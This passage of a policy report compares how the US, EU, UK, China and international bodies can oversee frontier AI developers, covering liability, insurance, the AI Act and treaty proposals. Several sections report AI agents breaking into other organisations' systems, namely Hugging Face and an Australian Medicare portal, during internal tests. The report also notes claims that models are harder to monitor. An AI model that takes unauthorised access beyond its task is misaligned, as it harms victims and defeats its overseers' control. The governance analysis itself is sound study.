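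Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can reveal information. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The three-week trial produced hundreds of pieces of evidence, and two former directors testified about their concerns over Sam Altman, according to AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). In a copyright case, a judge had earlier made OpenAI hand over its executives' social media messages (Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*). But lawyers request what helps their case, so they may never ask about a dangerous test that injured nobody.

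### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest known payment by a frontier developer followed a copyright case that three authors brought against Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies.

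In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims over pirated works, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. It also had to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them. The settlement released it only from claims about past conduct, so authors can still sue over later copying or over what its models produce. Anthropic did not have to delete a model or stop training.

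Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, because American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, even if the author can't prove any loss. For 482,000 works, the maximum would be about $72 billion. No similar rule provides damages for a dangerous near miss.

Courts are still deciding whether training itself infringes copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and ordered the company to stop and pay damages, though OpenAI could appeal. In New York, a judge has yet to rule on whether OpenAI's training was fair use, nearly three years after *The New York Times* sued. The judge accepted 56 briefs from outside parties in November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). A ruling against OpenAI would affect what developers can train on, but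 would not make the resulting models safer.

### The European Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon settle, for many claims, the dispute over whether software is a product or a service. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but they don't have to prove negligence.

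The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Companies can't use a contract to escape this liability, and they remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates or by failing to supply needed security updates.

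Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, recognised psychological harm and damage to personal property or data. Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, both because Hugging Face is a company and because OpenAI had not put the research model on the market. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

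A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier, including claims by companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company harmed by someone else's AI therefore still depends mainly on national law.

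### Protection from suits in exchange for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme similar to California's SB 813. Private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, would certify developers that met a higher standard of care. Certification would be optional, and certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models.

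Ball prefers oversight of whole companies rather than individual models. Certifiers could then examine internal use and research practices, which come up in most lawsuits only after an accident. He would authorise several certifiers to try different approaches, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

The protection covers only misuse, so a developer whose own agents attacked someone during a test could still be sued. This is still a large exception to liability, because misuse could include a criminal using a model to attack a hospital. Kierans and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm by outsiders if its security was inadequate. They want AI companies to keep a similar responsibility.

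But Kierans and colleagues do favour limiting liability for certified companies. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for American nuclear accidents and ensures that victims can be paid quickly. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the limit doesn't reduce the possible harm. For AI, a limit on total damages seems better than immunity for misuse, because certified developers would still pay for carelessness up to the limit. It would not restore their incentive to prevent harms above the limit, so the certifier would have to be strict.

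### Insurers

Insurers can influence a company before anything goes wrong, but many have started by excluding AI from coverage. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, published generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

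When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the company bears those losses itself, which may encourage caution, but the insurer has no reason to inspect the company. Specialist policies involve more scrutiny. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools performing worse than expected. It assesses each tool before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

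These policies mostly suit businesses that sell or use AI tools, not developers facing catastrophic claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that $300 million. Insurers also prefer independent losses, but one flaw in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

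Researchers disagree about whether insurers reduce risk or only price it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can be effective private regulators, because paying for accidents gives them reason to inspect customers, advise them and reward precautions. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often do little of this, because learning which precautions work is expensive and competitors can copy the result. An insurer may find it cheaper to raise the premium or limit what it pays.

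Insurers have improved safety in some fields. They began inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century, and John Rappaport found in 2017 that insurers of American police departments had influenced training and policies on the use of force. Cyber insurers became much stricter about customers' security after ransomware losses rose around 2020. These insurers could learn from many similar losses, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI accidents, so Abraham and Schwarcz's view fits frontier developers better for now.

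American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, and their insurers inspect the plants even though severe accidents are rare. Frontier AI developers have no such obligation, so a developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go uninsured.

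## The European Union, the United Kingdom and China compared with the United States

Frontier developers that sell models in the European Union are subject to its AI Act, which gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models that no American agency has under a law written for AI. The United Kingdom has a leading testing body but no frontier AI statute. China closely controls AI services offered to the public, but its published rules don't cover most internal use.

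Three things matter in each jurisdiction: who may demand information, inspect a model, order a change, stop a release or punish a developer; what developers must report; and which powers officials have used.

### The AI Act's enforcement articles

The act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now oversees these models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Four articles of the act set out the Commission's main powers, roughly in the order it would use them.

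Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the act requires and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to follow up on insufficient answers from the company or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

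Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

*Article 101* lets the Commission fine companies that refuse what the other articles call a "request". The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

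On a literal reading of Article 93, the Commission needs fewer formal steps to take a model off the market than to have it made safer. The basic duties the article mentions cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not the special duties for models with systemic risk. To demand better safeguards against such a risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious concern. The clause on withdrawing a model has no such condition, though a court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder measure first.

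None of the four articles provides for an emergency order. The US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, and it would be hard for the Commission to act that fast if a company resisted.

### The Code of Practice and compulsory reports

Article 55 sets special duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

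A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet the act's duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48, a news site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The act still binds companies that did not sign, but they must demonstrate compliance in another way.

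Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns of the model's involvement.

The act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the provider knows that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a large training run before it finishes, although it would learn little from the notice about what the model can do. American federal law has no equivalent requirement.

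Some of the feedback comes from sources other than developers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a complaints tool and a separate channel where companies that build on another company's model can report suspected violations by its provider. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Before the powers took effect, access depended on the companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, though the British institute had already tested it. OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

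The Commission first used Article 91 on 29 August 2026, 27 days after it gained the power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries of their training data and details of their copyright compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives "more than thirty" as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many companies received safety questions. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab48 says they included Chinese companies.

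In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

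Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A basic weakness of compulsory reporting is that it misses incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

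By late November there was no public record of a later step, such as an evaluation, a demand for safeguards, a withdrawal or a fine. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. But Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible, which suggests the Commission was still requesting information.

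Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have urged European leaders to go further and use every stage of enforcement, up to removal from the market. The three organisations also want the EU to check developers' claims about computing and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Checking these claims looks more urgent, since the Commission would need reliable evidence to defend a withdrawal in court.

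European data protection authorities have acted more forcefully under an older law. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. In August 2024, Ireland's authority took X to court, and X agreed to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train Grok. The agreement constrained training to protect personal data, not to limit how dangerous the model might become.

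### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Pistillo (*Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025) considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the agents' attacks.

The act covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market and AI systems that a provider puts into service, including for its "own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that recital 97 treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model usually has to be connected to tools and company files before staff can do useful work with it, so most models in internal use would count as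 being on the market.

Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes, but according to a 2024 European Commission document, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under more recent Commission guidance, a model counts as placed on the market if internal processes that use it are essential to a product for others. A coding agent that writes most of a developer's software could well meet that description.

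There are two good arguments against coverage. First, the recital, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI could say that its test fit that description. Second, the words "in the Union" may mean that the act does not apply if only engineers in San Francisco can use an internal system. Pistillo's example instead involves a developer that lets staff in its European offices use one. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so a court may have to settle the question.

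The case for coverage is therefore fairly strong when European staff rely on a model for commercial work, and weak when a model is only being tested in the United States. Developers have a wider duty for models they will sell in the EU, because the code requires them to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

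### Britain has a testing body and no statute

The British government decided in a 2023 white paper to rely on existing regulators rather than write a general AI law. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies with the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July mentioned suitable legislation. No bill followed, and *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation, partly to align with the Trump administration.

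A bill seems less urgent because the AI Security Institute already gives ministers test results that the Commission has struggled to get. Ministers may also fear that Britain would lose investment or the developers' goodwill if it imposed new duties.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but it can't compel ministers to introduce a bill. A week earlier, the government had listed no frontier AI bill in an update on its AI work. The cabinet committee that the prime minister announced in November lets ministers coordinate a response but gives them no new authority over developers.

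Until Parliament passes a statute, officials would have to use general laws:

| Law | Who enforces it | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Information Commissioner's Office | Demand information, inspect, halt data processing, fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Covers personal data only |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom | Investigate, fine up to 10% of worldwide revenue, ask a court to block a service | Covers certain online services, not training |
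| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Police and prosecutors | Prosecute unauthorised access to computers | Someone must have known the access was unauthorised |
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Health and Safety Executive | Enter premises, halt an activity that risks serious injury | Untested on frontier AI |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers | Make temporary emergency regulations | Needs a serious emergency; never used |

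Two UK regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom, have already affected frontier developers. In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train AI on British users' posts after the ICO raised concerns, and it resumed them that September with changes. Early in 2026, both regulators opened investigations over sexualised images that Grok had produced.

Britain's health and safety law, which deserves more attention than it gets, requires employers to protect people outside the company as well as staff, and lets an inspector order a dangerous activity to stop immediately. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an inspector could at least reach its offices. But the inspector would need to show a risk of serious personal injury, which is far easier with a faulty machine than with a model's score on a hacking test. The computers running the model might also be abroad.

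### China's published rules

China's main rules for AI developers are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued. If a service for the public could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials apply this rule to most public chatbots. They can also demand details of a model's training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend a service. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

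China's assessment is in effect a licence to release, and in that respect China has a stronger control than the other three. But the assessment mainly covers what a chatbot will write. The technical standard requires providers to test the chatbot with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The standard's 31 risks include subversion, discrimination and privacy violations, and a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

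China's 2026 rules on human-like services, which took effect on 15 July, also concern products for the public, such as AI companions. The December 2025 draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and security assessments for services with a million registered users. Before the rules took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. This suggests that large companies take such rules seriously, although these rules do little about dangerous capabilities.

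Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They add the law's first mention of AI, in a clause that commits the state to support research and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The clause creates no specific duty for developers. The amendments also raise the maximum fine for security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Separate rules give most network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident.

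The Interim Measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Other rules cover part of this gap. For example, since December 2023, some research into highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health has needed an ethics review. The developer's own committee usually carries out the first review, and outside experts then check the result.

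### Reported practice in China

Chinese officials can also influence companies in ways that the published AI rules do not mention. Company records show that a state-backed firm bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and appointed one of its three directors. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that the state had taken a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. A director can learn of a problem without waiting for a report and object before managers act.

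Other accounts rely on unnamed sources. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that CAC officials tested developers' models themselves, mostly on political questions, and in 2025 that the agency had told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. According to *The Information*, some staff at DeepSeek had handed their passports to its parent company.

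Travel limits keep knowledge in the country, but they also make it harder for an employee to resign and take a warning abroad, so they could weaken feedback. The instruction about chips is more relevant to training because it affected what developers could train with. These reports make it plausible that officials could stop a training run with a telephone call, but none describes officials doing so because a model was dangerous.

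### The four systems compared

The table shows the status of each link for the safety of frontier models. The Chinese entries are based on published law and apply to services offered to the public.

| Link | United States | European Union, under the AI Act | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Used | Used | Missing for AI safety; used under other laws | Used |
| Inspect a model | Voluntary | Held but unused | Voluntary | Used |
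| Order a change | Used | Held but unused | Missing for AI safety | Used |
| Stop a release | Used, under export law | Held but unused | Missing, apart from untested emergency powers | Used |
| Punish | Held but unused | Held but unused | Missing for AI safety | Used on smaller operators |
| Compulsory feedback | State incident reports; summaries of internal risk in California | Training notices, incident reports | None specific to frontier AI | Registration documents, cyber incident reports |

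The European Union has the most complete set of powers for frontier risks, although the Commission has so far used only the mildest. The United States has taken the most drastic action, using a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. China has used more of its powers than anyone else, but mostly to control the content of public chatbots.

### A dangerous capability in a model already in use

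The differences matter most when a problem appears before a release. Suppose engineers find that a model they use for internal coding can discover and exploit unknown flaws in common software. The developer has not released the model, and it has not attacked anyone. The developer and its staff are based in the jurisdiction in question.

In all four places the developer would know first and could act first, by restricting the model. The table shows who might come next.

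| Jurisdiction | Who outside would learn of it | When | Who could act first after the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in California | California's Office of Emergency Services | At the next quarterly summary | Commerce Department, by restricting foreign nationals' access |
| European Union | AI Office | When it asks, or when the developer reports on the model before release | Commission, after an evaluation |
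| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | If the developer gives it access | Nobody with a power designed for this |
| China | No regulator by law; possibly a state-appointed director | Unknown | CAC or another agency, probably by informal instruction |

Only California's route would regularly produce information about internal use without a request. But if the engineers made their discovery just after one summary, the state might wait three months for the next. Kwon and Casper point out that the state gets a summary, not the underlying test data. SB 53 also requires developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define the word. The state office can't restrict the model, so it would then have to alert a federal agency. An export order could bar foreign engineers from using the model, as the June order did at Anthropic, but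 their American colleagues could keep using it.

The AI Office might already know that the model exists from the notice about its training. But Kwon and Casper find that if the model stays internal, the office would mainly receive the developer's general safety framework. The office gets the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when the developer places the model on the market. The Commission could demand the test results under Article 91, but it would need a reason to ask. If it learned of the danger, it could evaluate the model and request safeguards, provided the act covers internal use. Its power to restrict, withdraw or recall the model would be less useful, because the model wouldn't be on the market.

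In Britain, the AI Security Institute might discover the capability before the developer did, if it were testing the model. It could brief ministers within days, who could warn the operators of vulnerable networks, as they did after the GPT-6.2 Astra test. But the developer could keep using the model. If the developer had not invited the institute to test the model, the government might not find out unless an employee spoke up.

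The published Chinese rules on generative AI would not require a report, because the model is not available to the public. If the model had found flaws in the developer's own products, separate rules would give the company two days to report them to the industry ministry, but the report might not mention the model. If officials did hear of the danger, China might respond fastest of the four, because they could instruct the company without a public legal process. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had told the company to stop using the model or to hand it over to a security agency.

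If the model then breaks into another company, compulsory reporting becomes much quicker. In China, a network operator would have four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident. A signatory of the European code would have five days. If the break-in met SB 53's definition of a critical incident, a developer covered by that law would have 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were in danger. Britain would require a report within 72 hours if personal data had leaked and people were likely to be at risk. In most cases, the law requires information only after the harm, although the useful warning was the discovery a few weeks earlier.

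A regulator could learn about significantly more capable models sooner if developers had to notify it whenever staff began using one. Kwon and Casper explain that this is difficult to write into law because a released product has a launch date, but an internal model may move gradually from experiment to daily use while engineers keep training it and connecting it to new tools. Each change can look too small to report, even if together they make the model much more dangerous. A workable rule could tie notification to events that a company can log, such as the first time a model gets permission to change production code, start a training run or reach the open internet.

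## The missing level above national regulators

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal evaluation broke into an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI says the agent did not read any patient records.

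OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, in a review of past runs that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September.

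The table lists what Australia could do to OpenAI at each date.

| Date | What Australia knew | Control actions over OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June: the breach | Nothing | Prosecute; stop buying or using OpenAI's products | Held but unused |
| 12 August: OpenAI knows | Nothing | Require a report of the breach | Missing |
| 10 September: the email | OpenAI's description | Ask for evidence and a briefing | Voluntary |
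| 24 September: public disclosure | OpenAI's account and the portal's logs | Prosecute; stop buying or using OpenAI's products | Held but unused |
| 6 October: the hearing | The same, with testimony | Question executives who agree to come | Voluntary |
| 6 October: the hearing | The same, with testimony | Pass a law that requires reports | Held but unused |

Australia's computer crime laws can cover acts committed abroad, but prosecutors would normally have to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised, which is difficult when an agent chose the target. They might also need US authorities to collect evidence. Refusing to use a company's products is simpler. In 2025, Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's software from government devices. In September, Australia took the portal offline five days after the email. This was the step that worked, but it controlled Australia's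 own website, not OpenAI.

At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported that a separate Senate inquiry had sent written requests to Altman and Dario Amodei. An Australian committee can summon people in Australia but cannot enforce a summons in California.

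OpenAI now promises to warn victims immediately, even with incomplete information. It told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 84 days, but OpenAI set this policy itself and can change it. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a law could bind a company that does business in Australia, but would have little force against a developer that doesn't.

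No international body has the authority to inspect a training run, to order a developer to stop, or to compel a company in one country to report to a government in another. The European Commission can make demands of foreign developers, but only under EU law and mainly because they sell in the EU. The UN Security Council can give binding orders to states, but the United States and China can each veto them.

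### What the existing bodies can do

In August 2025, the United Nations set up a scientific panel of 40 experts that publishes a yearly assessment of AI, and a global dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel's summary reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and neither body deals with military AI.

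Safety institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Its members, including Australia, compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but membership does not oblige them to warn each other about incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the other arrangements, it binds the states that ratify it. They must manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. But each state chooses how to apply these duties to private companies, and the treaty does not cover most research and development. States report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss a state's failure to comply but cannot penalise it.

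The OECD, which has run the G7's reporting framework since February 2025, asks developers how they manage risk and publishes their answers without auditing them. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a stronger promise in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, no international body had the authority to decide whether the new policy still met the Seoul commitments.

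| Body or agreement | Action | Feedback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Publishes assessments, convenes governments | Research, governments' statements | Voluntary |
| Network of safety institutes | Runs joint tests, compares methods | Members' results | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | Requires states to manage risks | States' own reports | Binding on states that ratify; missing for developers |
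| G7 reporting framework | Publishes companies' answers | Questionnaires | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Companies limit their own development | Companies' own assessments | Voluntary |
| US–China channel | One government warns the other | Whatever each government learns at home | Voluntary, with no known use |

### The US–China channel

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. During President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

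UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of that round. Public accounts do not show whether the round took place, what it produced or whether the channel is working.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they would create "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what these would be or when they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in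 charge of military AI*. A spoken understanding may still be useful, but outsiders can't tell when either side has broken it.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says a US-China incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff to handle the warnings. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that cites people close to the negotiations, adds that the rules should set deadlines and specify the consequences when a side fails to report.

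The Australian case supports Triolo's first point. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for up to 55 days, and no federal law required it to tell Washington once it found out. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's portal instead, and China had found the intrusion first and called, American officials might truthfully have said they knew nothing about it, and Beijing might have thought they were lying. The channel could therefore make a misunderstanding worse unless officials can quickly get the facts from the developer.

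The agenda may grow. Bessent said before the summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties would need to start well before release, since the model that entered the Medicare portal had not been released.

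Australia has agreed to its own AI dialogue with China, covering safety, governance and applications (UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*). Bilateral dialogues are quicker to arrange than a treaty, but each pair of countries would need a separate dialogue.

### Three proposals for a treaty or agency

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the strictest of these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the one at which European law presumes systemic risk, low enough to have covered even the larger open model that OpenAI published in 2025.

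States would register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. The limit is low because a small cluster can complete a large training run given enough time. At half its theoretical speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to complete 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would monitor the facilities, and governments would also use intelligence and whistleblowers. A violator would face sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or military force.

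*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries instead of companies. Each state would license and supervise its own developers, and the agency would check whether the state's rules and enforcement met an international standard. A state that failed would lose its certificate. Certified states would then refuse to import products made with its AI, and could stop selling it chips. The United States can similarly restrict flights by another country's airlines if that country's aviation regulator falls below international standards.

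This penalty would work well against a small country that wanted to attract careless developers, but much less well against the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers and designs most of the chips. Australia would have to give up American AI products to punish the country whose developer broke into its portal.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. Member states would run it together and ban such work everywhere else. The paper leaves open the hardest part of the proposal, how member states would enforce the ban.

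| Proposal | What it controls | Verification | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs, some research | Chip registers, monitored facilities, intelligence | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Trager and colleagues | National rules for developers, including rules on releases | Checks on each state's regulation | Loss of certificate, then trade restrictions |
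| Hausenloy and colleagues | All advanced development outside one institution | Left open | Left open |

### How an inspector could check a training run

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains how inspectors might check training without watching it happen. Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. An inspector would later examine some of the chips, ask the developer to account for each snapshot, and repeat parts of the training to check that the account was true.

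Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If an inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector would catch the violation about 95% of the time if the snapshots are genuine.

Unregistered chips are a bigger problem, because inspecting a sample of registered chips won't reveal them. Shavit would therefore track chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips, since few factories can make the most advanced ones, but inspectors would also have to find chips already sold.

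Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit on training computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match the performance that previously required 8 × 10²⁴. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training, but research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

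Measuring computation also reveals little about how a model behaves. An inspector could confirm the size of the training run that produced OpenAI's agent without learning that the agent had attacked a government website. Inspectors would learn of such attacks only if a treaty also required incident reports and access to developers' test records.

### Reporting a breach and punishing it

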